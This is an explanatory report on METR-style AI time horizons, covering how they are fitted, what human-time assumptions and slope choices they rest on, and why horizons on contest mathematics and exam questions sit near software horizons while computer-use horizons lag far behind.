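# Why AI time horizons run longer on contest mathematics and exam questions than on agentic software work

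## Time horizons and the tests they are computed from

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a person with the relevant skill takes, or would probably take, to do it. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed the measure at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems. They wanted a single scale for models of very different strength, because any one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) soon becomes too easy to tell the best models apart.

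Time horizons were first computed from software and research tasks. Researchers have since computed them for mathematics contests, programming contests, expert question sets and the operation of ordinary desktop programs. In a review of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for mathematics at a fairly similar level to those for software, and horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. In those figures, the wide gap is between work done in text, which includes both contest mathematics and software, and work done by looking at a screen. Many readers take the results across these domains to mean that AI is far ahead on exams and well behind on multi-step work at a computer. This report examines whether that gap between exams and computer work exists, how large it is and what could produce it.

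Forecasters extend the trend in horizons to estimate when AI systems could take over whole projects, so their forecasts depend on why horizons differ between kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the software trend to tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours), using a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a kind of work with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter is between five and seven doublings behind, or roughly three to four years. This estimate assumes that both trends rise equally fast, which may well be false, but it indicates how far off a forecast could be if it used scores on one kind of test to predict performance on another kind of work.

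### How METR builds a horizon

To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. It pays them bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean would. When METR has no successful timing, its staff estimate the length, as they did for 21 tasks in the original suite.

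These choices bias task lengths in different directions. Leaving out failed attempts tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who struggled most contribute no time. Hiring outsiders makes tasks look longer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a handful of issues from one of METR's code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A "two-hour task" is therefore best understood as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. METR recommends this reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its current estimates. The timings are also noisy. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four.

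Each model then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in the procedure METR now describes. A model cannot open files or run programs by itself, so METR places it in a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

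The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here P is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task's human time. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall each time human time doubles, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

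METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many of its tasks are variants of one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 makes β(log2 h − log2 t) equal to the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If β is 0.6, h and t must lie 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings apart, and 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5. The 80% horizon is then about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and the curve would put its chance of success at 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. A steeper slope brings the two points closer together: with β at 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 27 minutes. The value of 0.6 is realistic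 for METR's software tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. (The version of the formula that METR published in 2026 uses natural logarithms, and there the same curve has a β of about 0.87.)

Because only two numbers describe the whole curve, failures on very easy tasks can raise the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon, by flattening the slope. When METR edited one model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted 50% horizon fell, even though the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The curve is also a poor guide to very high reliability. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, far more than it has. This matters for automation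 because some jobs are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a system can manage, though it is often misread as how long the system can work unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Another common misreading is that the system has an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon when METR made the comparison, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. A different selection of tasks could therefore change the estimate considerably, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

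### What counts as one task

Human time is a meaningful measure of task length only if the unit of work is fixed, because otherwise short tasks could be combined into a "long" one. METR requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. By this definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could work in parallel and finish within the hour. Searching a vast text for a few facts isn't a long task either, because the searchers can divide up the text.

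METR's contrasting example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so extra workers would help little. A time horizon therefore measures serial labour, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives candidates three hours for fifteen problems, but a system that solves them all has completed fifteen separate tasks of about twelve minutes each, which is not evidence that it can complete a three-hour task.

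### Short-answer tests

In a short-answer test, the system reads a complete question and returns one answer or one program, which software then checks. AIME is a typical source of questions. In one 2024 problem, a woman walks nine kilometres and then stops at a coffee shop for a fixed time. The outing, including the stop, takes four hours at one walking speed and two hours 24 minutes when she walks 2 km/h faster. The solver must find how many minutes it takes when she walks 0.5 km/h faster than the slower speed. The answer is 204. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the software only has to compare two numbers.

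MATH is a larger collection of competition problems, many of them easier than AIME's. Each problem also has a single correct final answer. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists wrote to be hard for people outside the field, even with a search engine. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests. The system receives a full problem statement and submits a program, and the scorer runs the program on test inputs and checks its outputs.

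The system can reason at length before answering these questions, but in the standard format it takes no actions that change its surroundings. The question contains everything it needs beyond its own knowledge. Human times range from well under a minute for the easiest MATH problems to half an hour or more for hard science questions and contest programs. These times come from evidence such as contest time limits rather than paid timings like METR's, and the quality of that evidence affects how reliable the resulting horizon is.

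### Software agent suites

An agentic task requires a series of actions on files, programs or websites, where each action changes what comes next. METR computes its software horizons from three suites of tasks, which are HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), RE-Bench (which covers machine-learning research engineering) and SWAA (Software Atomic Actions). In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, mainly by adding 73 tasks from HCAST.

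| Suite | Tasks in 2025 | Tasks since January 2026 | Human time in the original suite | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files most probably contains a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how one data format maps to another, and write a script that converts it (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours each | Restore the performance of a language model with scrambled embeddings (its internal representations of words) |

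In HCAST and RE-Bench, the system receives written instructions and usually some starting material, such as code, data or documentation. It can run Python code and Unix shell commands, read the output, and try again until it submits or uses up its budget. A scoring program then evaluates the result, for instance by measuring how fast the submitted code runs. SWAA is also in the software collection, but it consists of single-step multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions about software. Kwa and colleagues added it because early models such as GPT-2 could not do anything longer, so the lower end of the "agentic" software curve is based on questions that involve no agency.

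When METR enlarged the suite, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The suites also favour what models are good at. Most HCAST tasks need no vision, and all can be solved by editing text through a shell, a choice that Kwa and colleagues connect to current models' relative strength in text. Automatic scoring also excludes much of the messiness of real work.

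### Computer use

Computer-use tasks are agentic tasks carried out with a mouse and keyboard through a graphical interface or a browser. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 of them, set on a virtual machine with real programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet, an email client and an image editor. One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser. The system receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text list of the names and positions of the elements on the screen), or both. It replies with a command to click at particular coordinates, drag, scroll or type, and then receives the new state of the screen. In the original experiments, the system could take at most 15 steps. Scripts grade each task by inspecting the final state of the machine, such as the saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookie store. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and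 the system gets credit for those only if it recognises this.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests systems only on tasks in a web browser. It provides working copies of four kinds of website (a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system), along with tools such as a map and an encyclopedia. One of the 812 tasks is to find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan an efficient route between them, and write the route into a file on the code-hosting site. The system sees the address, the open tabs and the content of the current page, as a screenshot or as text. It can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and go to other addresses. For questions with a written answer, the scorer compares the response with a reference, sometimes using a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. For all other tasks, a program checks the resulting page or the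 website's database.

People complete OSWorld and WebArena tasks quickly. Xie and colleagues timed computer science students on OSWorld and found a median of 112 seconds, although a considerable number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues reported an average of 110 seconds, while Xie and colleagues found a median of only 35 seconds on a sample of 100 tasks. A few slow tasks could explain why the average is higher than the median, but the samples and participants also differed. The OSWorld students were new to the programs, whereas METR's contractors are professionals in the field of the task, so human times from the two sources are not quite comparable. Because the typical task is so short, a low score on OSWorld or WebArena is informative about short tasks, but even a near-perfect score would provide little evidence about computer work that takes a person several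 hours.

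## How a horizon is computed for contests and question sets, and what the comparison found

METR bases its software horizons on its own test runs and, for most tasks, on timings of paid participants. It had neither for contests and question sets, so for METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng used others' published results on nine existing benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and tasks whose human completion times they could at least roughly estimate. Kwa and Cheng could compute a horizon from a score and a set of human times, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions they used to fill gaps in the public data.

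### From a public score to a horizon

Kwa and Cheng kept the S-shaped curve of the software study and added a term for guessing. A model that picks at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, however hard the question is, so its success rate never falls to zero. The standard way to allow for this is to raise the floor of the curve:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

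Here c is the chance of a correct guess. METR set it to 1/n for a question with n options, to 1/1000 for AIME, whose answers run from 0 to 999, and to zero for free-form questions. On four-option questions such as those in GPQA, a raw score of 85% becomes a corrected rate of 80%, because (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.8. If every question took an expert 30 minutes and β were 0.6, this correction would shorten the horizon from about 223 minutes to about 149.

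Some benchmarks publish results for each question or difficulty level, as LiveCodeBench does for easy, medium and hard problems. For these, METR could estimate both h and β by choosing the values that made the observed scores most likely. But many leaderboards give only one percentage for the whole benchmark, and one number can't determine two parameters. In those cases METR fixed β at 0.6, roughly its average on the software tasks, and chose the h that made the average predicted success across the benchmark's tasks equal the published score.

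A simplified case, which is arithmetic and not a METR result, makes the consequences visible. Suppose that every question in a benchmark takes a skilled person ten minutes and that guessing never works. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. With β at 0.6, the horizon lies 2.2 / 0.6 ≈ 3.7 doublings above ten minutes, at about 127 minutes. Other scores and slopes give these horizons:

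| Score on ten-minute questions | Horizon at β = 0.6 | Horizon at β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 90% | 127 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 98% | 15 hours | 95 minutes |

A high score on short questions therefore yields a horizon longer than any question in the test takes. The model in the last row was tested only on problems that take a person ten minutes or less, yet its computed horizon is 15 hours, or about an hour and a half if the slope is twice as steep. Small changes in a high score also have large effects on the horizon. On an exam with fifteen ten-minute questions and β at 0.6, a model with 13 correct answers has a horizon of 87 minutes, and one with 14 has a horizon of 211 minutes. A model with a perfect score has no finite horizon. METR acknowledges that many of its horizons are extrapolations beyond the range of task lengths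 in the benchmark, and that the errors can be large when a horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's median task.

METR tested the shortcut on its own software tasks, using only each model's overall score. The resulting horizons were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. This was a fairly easy test, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours and the assumed slope was the average for those same tasks. LiveCodeBench was harder, since its true slope is much steeper than the assumed 0.6. There, the shortcut converted the high overall score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a much longer horizon than the full method gave.

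The slope for LiveCodeBench depends on the human times assigned to its problems. METR assumed that a hard problem takes five times as long as an easy one, and noted that the ratio would have to be about 40 for the slope to match that of the software tasks. These ratios imply a β of about 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, so the right-hand column of the table is more accurate for programming contests than the left-hand one. METR suspects that hard contest problems are harder in ways other than taking longer.

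### Where the human times came from

METR's horizons for software and for the other domains share a formula, but the human times behind them differ greatly in quality.

| Benchmark | Source of the human times | Adjusted for human failures? |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Kwa timed himself on problems from the training set, without a calculator, and got 24 of 28 right | Yes |
| Mock AIME (AIME-style problems) | An assumed spread of 180 minutes over 15 questions | Yes |
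| LiveCodeBench | Rules of thumb for LeetCode problems: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard | No |
| GPQA Diamond | The average of two experts' time annotations for each question | No |
| OSWorld | Times from the original paper's human demonstrations | Yes |
| WebArena | Times from published recordings of people doing the tasks | No |
| METR's software tasks | Paid timings for most tasks, staff estimates for the rest | No |

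Much of the contest evidence therefore depends on one person's speed. The LeetCode figures are the approximate median times Kwa recalled from practising for job interviews on that site, and METR spread each of them between half and twice the median to represent variation among problems. If recent versions of LiveCodeBench contain more problems from Codeforces, a contest site with much harder material, the assumed times are too short. Kwa also based the AIME times on his own experience as a contestant. He had taken that exam four times and advanced three times to the national olympiads it selects for. Someone with less practice would need longer, so the same model scores would produce longer horizons.

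The adjustment for human failures matters even more. METR divides the time people spend on a problem by their success rate, on the grounds that a problem most people fail is harder than the time they spend on it suggests. If each person has a one-in-four chance of solving a problem and spends ten minutes trying, an employer would need four people on average, and 40 minutes of their combined time, to get one solution.

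AIME is an extreme example, again worked here as arithmetic on METR's assumptions. METR assumed that question times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and that the longest is five times the shortest. If the times for all 15 questions fit this pattern and add up to 180 minutes, they run from just under 5 minutes to about 24 minutes. METR then estimated how often a contestant with a typical score of about 10 out of 15, roughly among the top 250 in the United States, would solve each question, from 98% for the first to 10% for the last. Dividing each time by its solve rate leaves the first question at about 5 minutes but raises the last to roughly 4 hours (24 / 0.1 = 240 minutes), which is longer than the whole three-hour exam. The longest time is now almost 50 times the shortest, up from 5 times.

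The four-hour figure makes sense as the expected total time people of that ability would spend to get the problem solved. It poorly describes how much sustained work the problem requires, because no contestant spends four hours on it and the successful ones finish in well under one. A model that solves the last question has matched a rare 24-minute performance. Whether this deserves the same credit as completing a four-hour programming task is debatable and can't be settled from the horizon.

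METR made no such adjustment for its software tasks. Many of the people it hired failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lack of expertise or effort, so their failure rate would overstate the difficulty. METR notes that omitting the adjustment may bias the software horizons downwards compared with other domains. For example, if half of the competent and motivated attempts at a task fail, the adjustment would double the task's length. The comparison therefore somewhat favours mathematics. It favours computer use less, because participants in the OSWorld study completed 72% of the tasks and METR multiplied their times by only about 1.4.

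### What the comparison found

The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and METR's software tasks, with some estimates above that range. The software horizon was in the middle, at around 100 minutes. Horizons in this group were doubling every two to six months. The Mock AIME horizon was among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months, compared with about every four months for software since 2024. Growth looked even faster on a separate set of AIME results that METR had collected from scattered sources, probably because that set lacked models from early 2024.

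The fourfold range across domains is about as wide as the usual confidence interval on a single software horizon, so the order of the domains within it is not informative. Showing that models were ahead on contests in mid-2025 would require a larger difference than METR found, and the difference would have to remain after accounting for the adjustment for human failures, which lengthened the AIME and MATH horizons but not the software ones.

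Computer use was far outside the band. METR put the horizons on OSWorld and WebArena at 40 to 100 times shorter than those in the other group, or about 50 times shorter as of March 2025. The horizons were growing at a similar rate, and METR described computer use as about two years behind, which is consistent with a gap of five to seven doublings of around four months each. METR calls this domain "visual computer use", but systems can work on WebArena from a text version of the page and were still far behind there. METR suggested misplaced mouse clicks as a cause for OSWorld, but these might therefore explain only part of the gap.

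The study found more variety in other domains. For Tesla's driver-assistance software, METR converted the distance between human interventions into driving time, which doubled about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The data have several limitations. Leaderboards often omit the best models or mix systems with different scaffolds. For example, the earliest model on the LiveCodeBench leaderboard was Claude 3 Haiku, and METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up. Its choice of benchmarks may have favoured fast-moving areas, because developers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon.

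### When longer questions stop being harder

If success hardly falls as tasks get longer, the fitted curve crosses 50% far outside the data, at a point that is close to arbitrary. METR therefore excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

GPQA Diamond shows that a benchmark can stop giving a reliable horizon as models improve. Questions that took experts longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, a relatively weak model on this test, but this relationship was weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models compared. The best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so METR concluded that it could not robustly measure their horizons. It omitted individual results with a very low slope from its main chart.

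If a model answers 80% of 30-minute questions correctly after the correction for guessing, and β is 0.6, the formula gives a horizon of about two and a half hours. With β at 0.15 it gives about 300 hours, and with β at 0.1 about 7,400 hours. The longer horizons arise because the model's remaining errors have little to do with how long experts take, and they are not evidence that it can do several years of full-time work. Some of those errors may come from faulty answer keys, which affect short and long questions alike, and METR proposed a further analysis to check this.

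In video benchmarks, a video's length is a poor proxy for the work a question requires, because a person can skip to the relevant part. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would put the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes of video. To test whether irrelevant footage explained the slow decline, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video bears on the question. Success fell by less than one percentage point per doubling of the relevant footage, and the data were consistent with no decline.

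Payment was no better as a substitute for human time. In SWE-Lancer, a collection of real freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would complete it. This surprised METR, because price should roughly track an engineer's hours and the jobs resemble the software tasks on which human time predicts success well. METR still had no explanation six months later. A particular set of programming tasks may therefore lack a meaningful horizon, even though programming as a whole seems to have one.

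### Whose time counts

The popular impression that mathematics is far ahead comes partly from a different set of numbers. In July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. He described progress in terms of the time top humans need per problem, which rises from about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO.

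Wei explained these figures in an interview for Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). He said that someone very good at mathematics needs a second or two for a grade-school problem, and that the AIME and IMO figures are the exam time divided by the number of problems. The IMO allows four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each. The AIME and IMO figures are therefore based on the time allowed to every contestant, whereas the grade-school figure is an estimate of an expert's speed.

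The ladder and METR's horizons both use minutes of human time, but they measure different things. Wei's figure for each rung is the length of a typical question on a test that models had learned to handle. It uses no success rate or fitted curve. METR's figure is the length at which success would drop to one half, which can be many times the length of the questions. They also treat human skill differently. An AIME problem counts for about 10 minutes on Wei's ladder, while the hardest one counts for about four hours under METR's assumptions.

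METR's formula would not give a reliable horizon for the IMO result either. The three former medallists who graded the model's proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems. If each problem takes 90 minutes and β is 0.6, five out of six corresponds to a horizon of about 9.6 hours, while four out of six would have given 3.3 hours. Six problems are too few to distinguish between these values. The top rung also isn't a short-answer test, because IMO problems require written proofs that people have to grade.

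The choice of reference humans can change a horizon by more than a factor of ten, as Holmes and Schmitt (2026) show in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*. They applied METR's curve to 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people combine mathematics and programming to find a numerical answer. The site records how long after a problem's publication each user first submits the right answer. They took the AI results from MathArena, which repeatedly tests models on recent mathematics problems. The models could run code, with a limit of 200 calls per attempt.

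For their main estimates, Holmes and Schmitt defined a problem's human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solutions. They then repeated the calculation with smaller and larger groups of solvers:

| Solvers who define human time | Average human time per problem | GPT-5.4 horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 horizon | Gemini 3.1 Pro horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
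| Fastest 5 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Fastest 20 | 63 minutes | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 195 minutes | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

Every row uses the same model answers, but changing the definition of human time changes GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of 40. The average human time rises by a factor of only about 12. The horizon grows more because it exceeds the human times for most of the problems, and in that range small changes in the fitted curve have large effects. When human time is based on the five fastest solvers, only three or four of the 50 problems are longer than these models' horizons.

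The rows aren't equally credible. The site's clock starts when a problem appears, so slower entries include people who began hours or days later. Holmes and Schmitt therefore chose the five fastest solvers. They think their main estimates are probably lower limits on what a fixed panel of qualified solvers would have produced. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI tools, which would make the problems seem quicker to solve than they are for an unaided person.

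Whether Claude Opus 4.6 has a longer horizon in mathematics or in software depends on whether the mathematics reference is an exceptional solver or a good one. In its analysis of modelling choices, METR gave the model a software horizon of about 12 hours. With Project Euler's five fastest solvers as the reference, the model's mathematics horizon is less than a third of that. With the fastest fifty, it is about three times as long as the software horizon.

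Task lengths also depend on smaller decisions, such as how to average human times and whom to time. METR notes that using the ordinary average of successful times, rather than the geometric mean, would lengthen its software tasks by about 25%. The best engineers at AI companies would be faster than METR's contractors. METR considers consistency more important than any particular choice, and it has been consistent within the software suite. But the reference human differs between domains, and is a contractor for software, a PhD-level specialist for GPQA, a strong contestant for AIME and a computer science student for OSWorld.

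### Minutes are an uneven scale

A ratio between two horizons would be hard to interpret even if the human times were perfect. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 software tasks and the results of 26 AI systems.

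Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a set of statistical methods common in exam design. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues had described their own approach as an inversion of this theory, because it uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the answers. Nguyen and Fithian let the AI results help determine how hard each task was. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to convert human time into difficulty, constrained only so that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

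The curve was close to the straight line that METR assumes over most of the range from seconds to 30 hours, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a software task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes 3 minutes. A system therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

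To check that the bend was more than noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves did better than a straight-line model on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, which had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two models gave nearly the same results, so the finding barely changes the longest software horizons.

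The straight-line model in this test gave all systems the same slope. METR had already found that a shared slope predicts unseen results better than a separate slope for each system. This supports using one value of β within a domain, but not applying the software value to another domain. The steep slope on LiveCodeBench suggests that doing so can produce large errors.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of each system's ability, after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own revised horizons did. METR's trend may be a good record of rising ability on software tasks even where its conversion into minutes is off. But errors in that conversion would make comparisons between domains less reliable, because those comparisons depend on it.

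Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two requirements that any such scale should meet. Human time has to predict difficulty, and equal ratios of human time have to correspond to roughly equal differences in ability. METR uses its rule about slopes below 0.25 to check for violations of the first requirement. The cross-domain comparison doesn't check the second, and most of its benchmarks cover too narrow a range of task lengths to allow a check.

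The flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, falls within the gap between computer-use and software horizons. In mid-2025, computer-use horizons were around one to three minutes and software horizons around 100 minutes, a gap of five to seven doublings. The flat stretch accounts for about 3.9 of them. If difficulty in computer use followed the same curve as in software, more than half of the gap, measured in doublings, would represent very little difference in ability. No one has yet estimated such a curve for computer use, and it may well have a different shape.

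### Contests against software, and text against screens

In the 2025 evidence, horizons for contests and question sets were in the same band as those for agentic software tasks. The known biases point in different directions. The adjustment for human failures favours mathematics, while METR's reliance on contractors who don't know the codebase lengthens the software horizon because they take longer to finish the tasks. Either effect could amount to a factor of several. A two- or threefold lead for either mathematics or software could therefore go undetected in these data, but a lead of 40 to 100 times is much harder to reconcile with them.

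The gap to computer use is better established because its direction doesn't depend on any extrapolation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported at the time that the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld. People scored about 73%. The systems therefore failed most of OSWorld's tasks, which are mostly very short, but they could already solve most AIME problems, which take a strong contestant 12 minutes on average. None of the slopes or reference humans discussed here would reverse the direction of the gap.

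The size of the gap is much less certain. If every OSWorld task took the median time of 112 seconds, which METR's adjustment raises to about 155, a score of 40% would give a horizon of about 1.6 minutes with β at 0.6. The 127-minute horizon for a 90% score on ten-minute questions is nearly 80 times as long, which is within METR's range. The contest questions are only about four times as long as the OSWorld tasks, and the remaining factor of 20 comes from converting the difference between 40% and 90% into time. If β is 1.2 in both domains, that factor falls to about 4.5 and the whole gap to about 17 times.

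The same conversion could also close the gap quickly. At β = 0.6, a system that scored 95% on these OSWorld tasks would have a horizon of 77 minutes, within the range for mathematics and software, without having attempted any hour-long task on a computer. Researchers would need results for each OSWorld and WebArena task to find out which slope is right, and METR put collecting them at the top of its list of further experiments.

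## One answer against many dependent actions

A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate text before it answers, can abandon a failed approach to a contest problem and start again, much as a human solver crosses out work on scratch paper. The failed attempt uses time and computing power but leaves the problem unchanged, and the grader sees only the final answer. An agent's actions, however, change the problem it is working on. If it overwrites a configuration file by mistake, every later command runs against the wrong file. It also has to read the result of each action correctly, or it will plan the next one for a situation that no longer exists.

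Suppose a system gets 99% of small steps right. It would score 99% on an exam with 100 separate one-step questions, but it would succeed only about 37% of the time on a task that chains 100 such steps and fails if any of them is wrong, because 0.99 to the power 100 is about 0.37. Accumulated error could therefore explain why systems with excellent exam results might fail at ordinary computer work.

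### A constant rate of failure

The simplest model of such a chain comes from Oxford researcher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then decays exponentially:

P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's human time and h is the 50% time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The chance is the same whether an hour's work consists of six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps.

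The model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

Ord overlaid exponential curves on METR's published success rates and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter logistic curves, though he ran no formal comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours under a constant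 failure rate, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord cautioned that the human data pool people of different abilities, which could produce this pattern even if nobody recovered from mistakes.

### The ratio of 50% to 80% horizons

If Ord's model is right, every agent's 50% horizon should be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Published estimates provide a test.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
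|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as first published | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | a little over 1 hour | roughly 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | a little over 2 hours | roughly 4 |

Ord considered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to his prediction, given the noise. The figures for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, give a ratio much further from it. Those figures predate METR's correction of a fitting error. The error had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened 80% horizons generally, so the true ratio was probably smaller. The figures for Opus 4.6 were published after the correction. Its 80% horizon follows from METR's statement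 that the edit in the last row nearly doubles it, to over two hours.

If Opus 4.6 is credited with passing every task under 15 minutes, its ratio falls from roughly ten to roughly four, which is close to Ord's prediction. Most of the discrepancy with that prediction therefore comes from failures on short tasks. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should fail only 1.4% of 15-minute tasks. It should also pass about 94% of tasks lasting a little over an hour, but METR's curve puts Opus 4.6 at only 80% on these. Short tasks don't involve long chains of steps, so such chains can't explain the failures on them. Occasional blunders unrelated to task length are a more likely cause, and faulty tasks may also contribute.

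The published ratio may also exaggerate how flat the true curve is. METR fitted a range of alternative curves to the Opus 4.6 results, and reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. For recent models, most of the alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon and many raised the 80% horizon. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that removing these errors would shorten the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30% and lengthen their 80% horizons by about 20%.

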